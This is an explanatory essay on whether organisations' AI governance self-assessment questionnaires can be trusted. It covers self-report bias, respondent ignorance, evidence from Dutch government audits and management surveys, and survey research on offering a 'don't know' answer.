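# Can AI governance self-assessments be trusted? How to treat "don't know" answers and self-report bias

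## What is an AI governance self-assessment, and how can its answers go wrong?

An AI governance self-assessment is a questionnaire in which an organisation reports on its own AI systems or its oversight of them. A government department might use one to describe software that sorts benefit claims. A company might use one to state who approves new models and whether anyone monitors them after launch. Such safeguards and practices are called controls. Many questionnaires combine the reported controls into a maturity score, a number or level that reflects how many controls an organisation has and how developed they are.

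Self-assessment is practical because the organisation already holds the information, while a regulator who wanted it first-hand would have to find and pay inspectors. Its weakness is that the organisation is describing itself. Some answers are wrong because the respondent lacks the information to answer correctly, whether or not they realise it (respondent ignorance). Others are wrong because respondents distort their answers, usually in their own favour, which produces a systematic gap between their reports and the facts (self-report bias). Either error can lead to a false yes, a report that a control exists when it does not, and the two kinds of false yes look identical on the completed form.

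### Four instruments in use

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the secretariat recommends that a team that knows the service, the data and the design fill it in. The secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official responsible for the program to complete the assessment and publish the result before the system goes into production. The result places the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards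 the department must apply, such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. The tool also includes an instruction for questions that nobody knows the answer to.

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) has no such force. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by the European Commission, presented the final list in July 2020 after a pilot with over 350 stakeholders (European Commission, 2020). Developers and deployers use it to check whether a system meets seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The result is for the team's own use.

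In Australia, the research firm Fifth Quadrant built the Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool with sponsorship from the government's National AI Centre. Any organisation can fill it in online. The government's business website, in *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, offers it as a way for organisations to rate their maturity, compare themselves with others of the same industry and size, and get advice on what to improve. Nearly 250 organisations have completed it, and Fifth Quadrant has published the results in *Most Australian AI has no safety net*.

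The fourth instrument is the reporting form for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the form. The current version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is open to companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that use AI systems. Respondents mostly tick boxes or choose between "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and add free text. Taking part is voluntary. The OECD publishes the reports it receives, so governments, customers and competitors can all read a company's answers.

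### What a good answer is worth

These instruments serve different purposes, so respondents have different incentives to give favorable answers. A team that uses ALTAI to learn gains nothing from a false yes, because it would miss the advice it came for, but it may still want to finish quickly. The *AI Ethics Self-Assessment Questionnaire* from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, is listed in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Its three opening questions set a project's risk level, and lower-risk projects get fewer questions, so a respondent who rates the risk low also saves time. The GSMA also suggests keeping the answers for reporting and potential auditing, so an auditor may later see what a team wrote in order to learn.

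Benchmarking can give firms a reputational reason to inflate their scores. The Australian website describes responsible AI to businesses as a strategic advantage that can strengthen customer trust and brand reputation. A firm that wants those benefits would like to score above its industry's average, and an honest firm looks worse if its peers have inflated their scores. The temptation should be stronger when results are published, as in the Hiroshima process reports, than when only the firm sees them.

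Needing permission to proceed gives people a more tangible reason to answer favourably. The UK Home Office's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* ties each of its 146 questions to a stage of project governance, and 95 of them are mandatory for high-risk or business-critical systems. Canada also requires departments to complete its assessment before putting a system into production. By then people have spent money and promised dates, so a bad answer means wasted money and missed deadlines. In Canada, a lower impact level also brings lighter requirements.

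Answers can also become false over time. In the Home Office bank, 87 of the 146 questions concern planning and design and only 11 concern monitoring and maintenance, so many answers must describe what a team intends to do. A sincere yes at the design stage becomes false if the team later drops the plan and nobody revises the form. Canada addresses this in principle by requiring a second assessment before production and scheduled reviews after that.

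The last use is legal compliance, where a good answer can mean access to a market.

### Where the law relies on self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on companies' self-assessments for much of its regulation of high-risk AI. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit (European Commission, *AI Act*). Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (roughly, the company that develops it and offers it under its own name) must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment.

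The Act sets out two procedures for assessing the uses listed in its Annex III. In one, a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. In the other, called internal control, the provider checks itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. For the eighth, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied official European standards or the Commission's own specifications, where those exist. High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedures for those products.

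Internal control is a review of documents, so it is broader than a questionnaire, but the same weakness applies. The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a copy of the law that the non-profit institute hosts, gives the provider three tasks:

- verify that its quality management system complies with the Act;
- examine the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements;
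- verify that the design process and the monitoring after launch are consistent with that documentation.

Providers also carry out an earlier self-assessment. A system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). The provider makes that judgement itself and documents it.

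In the European Commission's *Recital 125*, the legislators cited the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks as reasons why providers should generally assess such systems under their own responsibility, "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 lets the Commission move these systems to outside assessment later. Before doing so, it must consider how effective internal control has been at preventing harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

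The duty does not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change internal control for the listed uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an updated timeline. A provider preparing now has to decide largely for itself what many of the requirements mean in practice.

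The amendment also instructs the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to write a questionnaire template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which certain organisations that use high-risk systems will have to carry out. It provides for fines on companies under the AI Office's supervision that give it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. The fines should discourage false answers, though only to the extent that companies expect a request. Of the instruments described above, only the Canadian assessment already imposes a binding duty, and that duty applies only to government.

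### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, following a scheme the psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed in 1984. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls the relevant facts, judges what answer those facts support, and reports an answer. The scheme comes from surveys of individuals, many of which ask about the respondent's own life. It also applies to organisations, but there the relevant facts are often in files or known only to other people.

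In Question 13 of the Hiroshima form, the OECD asks what an organisation does after deployment to monitor and respond to incidents, emerging risks and misuse. The first checkbox reads "Conduct post-deployment monitoring". A compliance manager at an insurer that runs nine AI systems, for example, could answer this question wrongly.

She first has to decide what "monitoring" means, because the box comes with no definition. It could mean an automatic alert when a server goes down, or a regular comparison of the system's claim decisions with those of an experienced human. If she honestly ticks the box with the alert in mind, a reader who has the comparison in mind will believe something false.

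Suppose she does have the comparison in mind and recalls the monitoring plan that a committee approved at launch. She does not know that the analyst who ran the monthly checks changed jobs in March and that nobody took them over, so her answer is false even though she remembers the plan accurately.

Or suppose that she asks around and learns that three of the nine systems get a proper check. Now she must decide whether that is enough for a tick, and she doesn't know the threshold. Some instruments set one. The GSMA's *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool*, for example, lets an organisation choose a maturity level only if it meets all the criteria for that level and the levels before it. Without such a rule, two managers with the same facts can give opposite answers.

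At the last step, she can give a wrong answer even when she knows the right one. Suppose she understands the question, knows that all nine checks lapsed in March, and knows that the honest answer is to leave the box empty. She ticks it anyway because the report will be public, two competitors have ticked the box, and her director does not want a gap. A clearer definition or a better filing system would have helped her in the first three cases but not in this one.

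In practice, these steps are harder to separate. Someone who hopes to tick the box has a motive to choose the generous meaning of "monitoring" and to stop searching once they find a reassuring document. Bias towards a favourable answer can therefore affect the earlier steps, sometimes without the respondent noticing.

Respondents may also satisfice, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the accurate one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word for decisions in general, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in 1991. A satisficing respondent skims the question, skips most of the recall and judgement, and reports something plausible. This differs from ignorance because the respondent could have found out the answer, and from shading because the respondent need not be trying to look good. Forms with more than a hundred questions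 encourage satisficing, as do deadlines. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote a guide partly to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. This suggests that answers had been uneven.

### Random and systematic error

What these mistakes do to the results depends on whether they cancel out. Random error scatters answers around the truth, too high in one organisation and too low in another, with no lean in either direction. Systematic error pushes answers the same way. For a maturity score one can write

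reported score = true score + b + e

where *b* is the systematic part, shared by all respondents, and *e* is the random part, which differs from one to the next and averages zero.

If the random errors in a score out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points, averaging the scores of *n* organisations reduces it to 15 divided by the square root of *n*, because positive and negative errors largely offset each other. That is 3 points with 25 organisations and 1 point with 225. But if every respondent also overstates by 10 points, the average will be about 10 points too high however many organisations respond. A larger survey narrows the margin of error without removing this bias, which makes the inflated average look more reliable.

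Shading answers generally produces systematic error. Ignorance often does too, rather than producing only random error, because people who do not know the answer tend to make similar assumptions. If compliance managers generally assume that an approved policy is followed in practice, their ignorance produces far more false yeses than false noes, and a larger sample will not remove the excess.

Yes-or-no questions can also make rare controls look more common than they are, even when every respondent is honest. Suppose that 20 organisations in 100 have a control, and that one respondent in ten carelessly ticks the wrong answer, whether or not their organisation has it. Two of the 20 report "no" and eight of the other 80 report "yes", so the survey shows 26 organisations with the control instead of 20. The total is too high because more organisations lack the control than have it, so more of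 the mistakes are false "yes" answers. For a control that 80 in 100 have, the same error rate gives 74, an understatement.

Averaging also helps only when the question is about a group. A ministry assessing a whole industry can tolerate a good deal of random error, but an official deciding whether one particular system may go live has only a single form, so the errors can't cancel out.

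## Does the person answering know?

One person usually fills in the form for the whole organisation, answering for many teams, suppliers and systems, some of which they have never heard of. In a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives, covered in GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*, about two-thirds of the companies let employees outside the IT department build their own AI tools, and only half reported high visibility into what those employees do. At many of the rest, the person filling in the form would be answering for tools that nobody had told them about.

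The person answering may not know whether a control exists, for instance because a subsidiary runs its own approvals. She may know that it exists but not whether it works, or whether anyone has checked. If her company bought the system, the supplier may operate the control and tell her little about it. Or she may have all the facts but not understand the question. A clearer form would fix only this last problem. A phone call might settle whether a control exists, but if nobody has ever tested it, no colleague can tell her whether it works.

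### The Dutch inventory

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose Dutch name is Algemene Rekenkamer, asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years, and to answer questions about each one. All of them replied. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were running experiments. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) counts how often the answer was "unknown":

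| What the organisations did not know | Systems | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a system in use performs as expected | 42 | 120 | 35% |
| Whether anyone had made a risk assessment | 74 | 287 | 26% |
| Which risk class of the AI Act applies | 42 | 287 | 15% |
| Who developed the system | 19 | 287 | 7% |

The 287 are the systems in use plus the running experiments.

The second row is the most surprising, because the auditors asked about a documented assessment, and checking whether one exists takes no technical skill. The organisations said there was no assessment for another 81 systems. The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) combines the "no" and "don't know" answers and reports that organisations "say they have not weighed up" opportunities against risks for more than half their systems. They said this for only 28%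 of systems, and said they didn't know for another 26%.

The problem in the first row is harder to fix. The auditors noted that some organisations had set no goals in advance, which leaves nothing to check the system's results against. A later audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026), found a similar gap at the Dutch police. The police use an algorithm called iTrechter to search data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for suspicious patterns, and officers decide which hits to follow up. The auditors checked 48 risks against evidence and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. But the police kept no record of what the hits led to for the highway team that the auditors studied, so nobody could say how many hits officers had pursued or how many of those had produced a result. A well-informed respondent could truthfully report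 many controls and still not know whether iTrechter is useful.

Suppliers account for some of the other gaps. The organisations had bought 83 of the 287 systems from outside parties, and one organisation told the auditors that there was now a real chance of bringing in AI without knowing it. The benefits agency UWV had reported ten systems in use, three of which were AI components inside widely used software such as Jira and Trello, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written government answers to the lower house of parliament. UWV has since switched those components off. Other agencies may well run the same software, and one that had not looked for such components would have reported fewer systems and appeared to have less AI to govern.

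The last kind of ignorance, about what the question means, is visible in the risk classes. Three organisations reported systems for comparing fingerprints, and one classed its system as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The auditors pointed out that the organisations may use the systems differently, and under the AI Act the class depends on the use. Different uses can't explain all the uncertainty, though. Another organisation's entries looked like answers on the form but were placeholders. It said that it had classed its simpler AI as minimal risk and its advanced image and text systems as limited, and that it expected to change some of the classes when it did the actual classification.

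These problems also occur outside AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) found that ministries did not know what type of cloud they were using for 26% of the 1,588 cloud services they reported.

The Dutch counts could understate or overstate how much the organisations didn't know. The auditors did not verify the answers, so nobody outside the organisations has checked the 132 systems reported as having a risk assessment. Any system an organisation had forgotten would be missing from the table rather than counted as an unknown. Both points suggest that the table understates ignorance. But the state secretary for digital affairs described the exercise as a self-assessment with a short turnaround, and organisations might have resolved some of the unknowns if they had had more time to ask around.

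The follow-up was less informative than the review. Some organisations had told the auditors that they weren't sure whether they were using systems that the AI Act would ban from February 2025. In November 2024 the government's central information office asked every ministry to report any such systems, and sent guidance on how to recognise them. The ministries reported none, according to the state secretary's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). But they had to give details only of systems that they judged to be banned or to fall under an exception, so the government has no complete central list of the systems they considered. A ministry that had barely looked could have given the same answer as one that had searched thoroughly.

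### Managers who think they know

An "unknown" answer at least shows that something is missing. Respondents who are wrong without realising it are a bigger problem, and the Dutch review could not detect them because the auditors had nothing to compare the answers with. The best-known comparison of this kind comes from research on how well factories are run.

In the World Management Survey, economists had interviewers telephone plant managers and ask open questions on 18 topics, such as how they track performance and set targets. The interviewers scored each topic from one to five against a fixed grid. The managers did not know the scoring method, and the interviewers knew nothing about how the firm was performing. At the end, managers rated their firm's management overall, also from one to five, leaving out their own performance so that modesty would not distort the answer.

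*Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007) reported results for more than 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in Europe, the US and Asia. The interviewers' scores correlated with productivity, sales growth and return on capital, which is a good reason to think they measured something real. The managers' own ratings correlated poorly with both those scores and the firm's business performance, in every region and in well-run and badly run firms alike.

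The result has two possible explanations, and the study's design does not separate them. PEDL (2017), a policy review that draws on this research, suggests that managers do not know how well their own firm is managed, or what effective management is, or both. A manager who gives his firm a four may know exactly how his plant tracks output but not know that other plants do it much better.

How far the finding carries over to AI depends partly on the question. Respondents need less knowledge to answer a questionnaire that lists specific controls, since they can say whether a monthly check takes place without knowing what good practice looks like. A question like "How mature is your AI governance, from one to five?" is much closer to the one the plant managers answered so badly. Plant managers are also probably better placed to know the facts than most compliance managers, since they can walk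 through the factory and look. On balance, I expect ratings of AI governance to be no more accurate than the factory ratings, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test.

 

In August and September 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY asked the 975 executives mentioned above to identify the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly (EY, 2025). Among chief risk officers, who are ultimately responsible for these risks, the figure was 11%.

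The 12% figure can be read in two ways. IT Brief Asia, a technology news site, took it to be the share of executives who got all five answers right. If so, and if the five answers were independent, the typical executive could have got each one right about 65% of the time, because 0.65 to the fifth power is about 0.12. That would be a moderate gap in knowledge. If 12% is the average for a single risk, executives chose wrongly almost nine times in ten, which would be close to total ignorance. EY also decided which controls counted as appropriate, and it sells advice on the subject. Under either reading, the risk officers did no better than their colleagues, and they are among the people most likely to sign a governance questionnaire. The test did not cover whether they knew which controls their own companies had.

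### Do the weakest overrate themselves most?

Psychologists have a larger body of evidence on self-ratings, though it concerns people judging their own abilities. In 2014 Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses on abilities ranging from academic work to sport and medical skills. The average correlation between self-rating and measured performance was 0.29, which means self-ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance. People rated themselves more accurately on specific skills than on broad ones, which fits the case for asking about specific controls.

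A stronger popular claim is that the least able people overrate themselves most. It comes from experiments that Justin Kruger and David Dunning published in 1999. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring, repeats their well-known finding that students in the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning explained this by arguing that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise when someone has done it well. If the claim held for AI governance, the organisations with the worst oversight would be the most confident about it.

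However, the same pattern can appear even if weak performers are no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how good they are and everyone guesses their percentile at random. The bottom quarter's true average is 12.5 and its average guess is 50, so it overrates itself by 37.5 points. The top quarter's true average is 87.5, so it underrates itself by the same amount. If people also like to think of themselves as above average, and their guesses centre on 62, the bottom quarter's average guess matches the 1999 figure. The top quarter still underrates itself, as high performers tended to do in the original studies, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

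Later researchers looked for effects that this arithmetic could not produce. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared measured and self-rated intelligence in 929 people and found little sign that low scorers' errors in rating themselves followed a different pattern. In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths used much larger samples and found that low performers were somewhat worse at judging whether their answers were right. So the effect may be real, but much smaller than the famous figure suggests.

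*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) offers another explanation. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks, and a given task is harder for someone with less ability. The paper also cites a 2011 study by Miller and Geraci in which weak students overestimated their results by more than strong ones but were less confident in their estimates, so they seem to have had some inkling that they were wrong. A form that records only a tick loses that doubt, which is one argument for letting respondents express it. Training may also help. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Kruger and Dunning found that teaching people the skill made their self-estimates much more accurate.

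A regulator can expect organisations with weak controls to overstate them by more on average, if only because they have more room to overstate. But a regulator cannot tell from a high self-rating whether an organisation is weak or strong. In the factory survey, the ratings were as uninformative for good firms as for bad ones.

### Asking a second person

Researchers call someone who answers on behalf of a whole organisation a key informant. One way to test a key informant is to ask someone else in the same organisation the same questions.

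Researchers for the World Management Survey interviewed managers at two plants in each of 222 manufacturing firms, using a different interviewer for each plant. The two scores had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.89 when a second person listened in on the same call and scored it separately. Scoring differences therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement. The rest comes from the managers or from the plants, and the plants can differ a lot. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed some 35,000 American manufacturing plants and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Two managers can therefore give opposite answers and both be right about their own plant, in which case a single answer from head office will be wrong about at least one of the plants.

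Personnel researchers have also found error in informants' answers. In 2001, Patrick Wright and colleagues reported three studies in which several people described each organisation's personnel practices, and concluded that a single respondent's answers contained large amounts of measurement error.

Disagreement is more informative when both people are answering about the same control in the same system. Suppose two people at each of 100 organisations answer a yes-or-no question of this kind, and 30 pairs disagree. One person in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are false. The other 70 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the answers alone only place the true error rate between 15% and 85%. They also don't show which person was mistaken, or whether the cause was ignorance, a different reading of the question or a deliberate false yes.

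It also matters who answers. The World Management Survey interviews middle managers, such as plant managers and heads of hospital departments, because they are senior enough to make decisions but still in touch with daily work (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, *World Management Survey at 18*, 2021). Most AI surveys question more senior people. In EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), an earlier survey in the same series, chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other senior executives were. The two groups may simply have different responsibilities, but a company's answers could depend on which executive responded.

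Asking two people also does not help much if both rely on the same source. At the insurer described earlier, a member of the committee that approved the monitoring plan would probably have confirmed the compliance manager's false answer, but the analyst who used to run the checks would have known it was false.

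## Should the form offer a "don't know" answer?

Suppose the compliance manager at the insurer suspects the monthly checks have lapsed but cannot confirm it before the deadline. On the Hiroshima form she can tick the monitoring box or leave it empty. Unless she explains her uncertainty in the free text, readers will think she knows more than she does.

Survey researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether to offer respondents an explicit "don't know", mostly in the context of opinion polls. Some worry that without the option, people who have no opinion will invent one. Others worry that people who do have an opinion will choose "don't know" to save effort. A governance form asks for facts, and for factual questions the research mostly favours offering the option, because few people who say "don't know" turn out to know the answer. But those findings come largely from quizzes where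 looking up the answer is cheating, whereas people filling in a governance form are expected to look it up.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In the late 1970s the political scientist George Bishop ran a survey that asked about repealing a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. A third of the respondents took a firm position for or against, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short University of Cincinnati notice about his work.

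In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked different groups different versions of questions about three made-up issues, then repeated the experiment. They concluded that people answered largely because they felt pressured by the wording of the questions and by what interviewers did when someone said "don't know".

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same with real legislation. In a 1980 study, around a third of respondents favoured or opposed acts on monetary control and agricultural trade that hardly any of them could have heard of. Schuman and Presser also tested filter questions, which ask whether the person has an opinion before asking what it is. Filters typically raised the share of people who said they had no opinion by around 20 percentage points. They used the term "floaters" for people who give an opinion when there is no filter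 but say they have none when there is one, and admitted that they understood little about them. A floater might have no opinion, or might have one and use the filter to avoid explaining it.

*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policies that did not exist. People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to do so, while those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely. If that pattern holds at work, an enthusiastic AI lead with patchy knowledge is more likely to invent an answer than a colleague with no interest in the subject.

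These studies apply only partly to governance forms. A compliance manager filling one in has no interviewer waiting for a reply. But a mandatory field that offers only "yes" and "no" also pressures her to answer, as does a job title that implies she should know.

### The case against the option

Jon Krosnick and colleagues published the most influential case against a no-opinion option in 2002. They analysed nine experiments, in three household surveys from around 1990, that offered the option to only some respondents. If the option removed only invented opinions, the remaining answers should have been more consistent when people were asked again later, and more responsive to meaningful changes in the question. They did not improve on either measure. People with less education and people making little effort were more likely to choose the option, and respondents chose it more often late in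 the questionnaire. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that it mainly encourages satisficing, where people avoid the effort of thinking a question through, and that researchers therefore lose answers without improving the quality of their data.

Many pollsters followed their advice. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) cites a review of 180 media polls on factual questions in which fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure".

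Polls have since moved online, and *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested the advice there. The researchers asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions and offered a randomly chosen half of the respondents a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip any question. Respondents without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with it skipped or said "don't know" to 2,868 of 19,240, or 15%, and to 38.5% on the estate tax. One respondent, who had said "don't know" about that tax and later had to answer the same question without the option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

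This matters for any form whose designers assume that an unsure respondent will leave a blank. Almost nobody did.

Their other results support both sides. Among people who gave an opinion, offering "don't know" moved the balance between support and opposition by an average of one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance and is what Krosnick would have predicted. But among people who knew little about politics, the balance on the estate tax moved by 10 points. Respondents who had the option and still gave an opinion were also surer of it than those without the option, with the largest difference on the estate tax.

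When "don't know" answers count in the total, average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it. These figures are the closest match to a governance survey, because a ministry that publishes the share of organisations with a given control is reporting the same kind of number. A form without the option would therefore give it a higher share. Pew Research Center saw an effect of similar size in its own online experiment, where the option changed one American result by 11 points and drew people about equally from the "some confidence" and "not too much confidence" categories. Pew was inclined to offer the option online because it lets people express their opinions more precisely.

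Krosnick's warning about effort still applies to long questionnaires, such as the Home Office's 146-question form. If "don't know" answers become more common towards the end, whatever the subject, respondents are probably tired. A designer can check this by varying the order of the sections between respondents.

### Do people who say "don't know" know the answer?

Nobody can verify whether a "don't know" to an opinion question is sincere, but if the question is factual, a researcher can press the person for an answer and check whether it is right.

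The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that a "don't know" option hides some of what people know, because two people with the same partial knowledge can get different scores if one guesses and the other admits doubt. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2000), he objected to treating "don't know" and a wrong answer as showing the same lack of knowledge. He later recommended leaving the option out, as designers of school tests do.

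Several experiments have since produced evidence against Mondak's view. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance. Robert Luskin and John Bullock ran two national experiments in the United States in which they discouraged "don't know" answers. On questions with a list of options, the share of correct answers rose only because more people guessed. They wrote that anyone looking for "large caches of hidden knowledge" should look elsewhere, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011). Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model of people's answers and concluded that "don't know" indicates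 even less knowledge than a wrong answer. Other researchers still side with Mondak, especially on whether some groups are more reluctant to guess than others.

Luskin and Bullock also estimated how much guessing inflates a score. They treated every wrong answer as a failed guess. Someone who guesses among four options is right one time in four, so every three wrong answers imply one lucky right answer, which the correction subtracts. When the researchers discouraged "don't know", 60.7% of the answers were correct, and the correction reduced that to 47.1% (Shen and colleagues). By this estimate, about 22% of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

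*Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, a technical appendix that draws on four earlier studies, estimates that offering a "don't know" option loses the correct answers of roughly 3% of the people who know. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and 700 of them know the answer. The option loses 21 correct answers from those 700. Without it, if the other 300 guess at random, 150 of their answers will be wrong. The option therefore removes more wrong answers than correct answers from people who know, as long as at least one in seven of the 300 will admit they don't know. A colleague can also see a "don't know" on the form and correct it, while a false answer looks like any other.

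Newer and larger studies have mostly similar results. Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* reports a 2021 experiment with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Respondents chose "don't know" most often on factual questions. Offering it lowered the share of correct answers among all respondents but raised it among those who gave an answer, so it drew away some people who knew the answer and a larger proportion of those who would have guessed. *Examining the effect of allowing an escape hatch in question scales* covers six scales, some of them tests of reasoning or scientific knowledge, with 1,520 online respondents. The effects varied by scale.

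The exception most relevant to regulators is Brown and Pope's *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (2021), which repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. Like Luskin and Bullock, they found no hidden knowledge on two of them, but they found some on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Brown and Pope attribute this to quality checks, which have taught these workers to avoid mistakes, so they say "don't know" when they are fairly sure but not certain. A company that faces a fine for incorrect information has a similar reason to be cautious. The better a regulator enforces accuracy, the more knowledge it should expect to find behind "don't know", unless that answer also creates work for the company.

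### How a governance form differs from a quiz

Luskin and Bullock could subtract lucky guesses because they knew the right answers to the quiz. A regulator who receives 300 governance forms doesn't know the right answers, so if 40 respondents guessed "yes", the regulator can't identify those guesses or correct for them afterwards. The guesses have to be prevented, which makes a "don't know" option more valuable on a governance form than on a quiz.

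Guesses on a governance form are also unlikely to be random. Shen and colleagues studied questions on which Americans have a partisan reason to prefer one answer, such as where Barack Obama was born. They assigned 1,253 online workers to different versions of the questionnaire. With no "don't know" option, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their party. When they added the option and an introduction that discouraged guessing, the gap shrank to 21 points. They concluded that the gap came mainly from people who did not know and guessed in their party's favour, rather than from people who knew the truth and denied it. Because they made both changes at once, the option alone may have a smaller effect.

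A compliance manager who does not know whether monitoring takes place, but hopes it does, is in much the same position. The Dutch inventory suggests how many extra "yes" answers a forced choice could produce. Organisations reported a risk assessment for 46% of their systems. If the auditors had offered only "yes" and "no", and the unknowns had split in the same proportion as the other answers, the figure would have been 62%. Some of the extra "yes" answers might have been true, but the respondents would have had no basis for them.

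One difference between quizzes and governance forms counts against offering "don't know": people filling in a governance form can look things up. On a quiz, "don't know" means that the person doesn't have the answer in her head, but on a governance form it may only mean that she did not ask a colleague. The experiments on hidden knowledge did not measure this, because participants could not go and ask. Krosnick's objection about effort is therefore stronger here. A governance "don't know" could hide a good deal of the organisation's knowledge, even if it hides almost none of the respondent's own. This is a good reason to add a follow-up question but a weak reason to remove the option, since a respondent who would not ask a colleague is unlikely to do so just because the form offers only "yes" and "no".

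### What AI governance forms do now

Some of the instruments described earlier have no "don't know" option. An empty box on the Hiroshima form could mean that the company lacks the control, that the respondent did not know, or that the company preferred not to discuss it. A respondent can explain which in the OECD's free-text fields, but a reader who counts ticks across companies will miss the explanation.

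The GSMA's maturity tool handles uncertainty indirectly. An organisation must meet every criterion for a level, so an honest respondent who is unsure about one has to choose a lower level. This prevents a false yes, but the level alone does not show whether the organisation failed the criterion or was unsure about it.

Canada's instruction for questions that nobody can answer matters mainly for the score.

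The Netherlands Court of Audit made the most use of "don't know" answers because it published them question by question, although its English summary omits that detail.

Publishing the number of "don't know" answers also helps readers judge the other answers. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident the others were. This suggests that readers should trust "yes" answers less when many respondents say "don't know". The Dutch organisations did not know whether 35% of their systems in use performed as expected, so some of those that said "yes" were probably unsure. Graham's data come from surveys of the public, and nobody appears to have checked whether the same holds for organisations.

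### Four options instead of one

A single "don't know" option would still mix up several situations. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior!?* (Wetzelhütter, 2020) lists reasons for choosing it other than lacking knowledge, including not understanding the question, being unsure what the points on the scale mean, and holding a mixed or neutral view when the scale has no middle. The insurer that checks three of its nine systems is an example of the last. Its manager knows the facts, but if the only other answers are "yes" and "no", she might choose "don't know" because neither fits. Adding "for some systems" would give her an accurate answer. SCRIPT, an agency of Luxembourg's education ministry, similarly advises questionnaire designers to offer "not applicable" or "no opinion" where that would be more correct.

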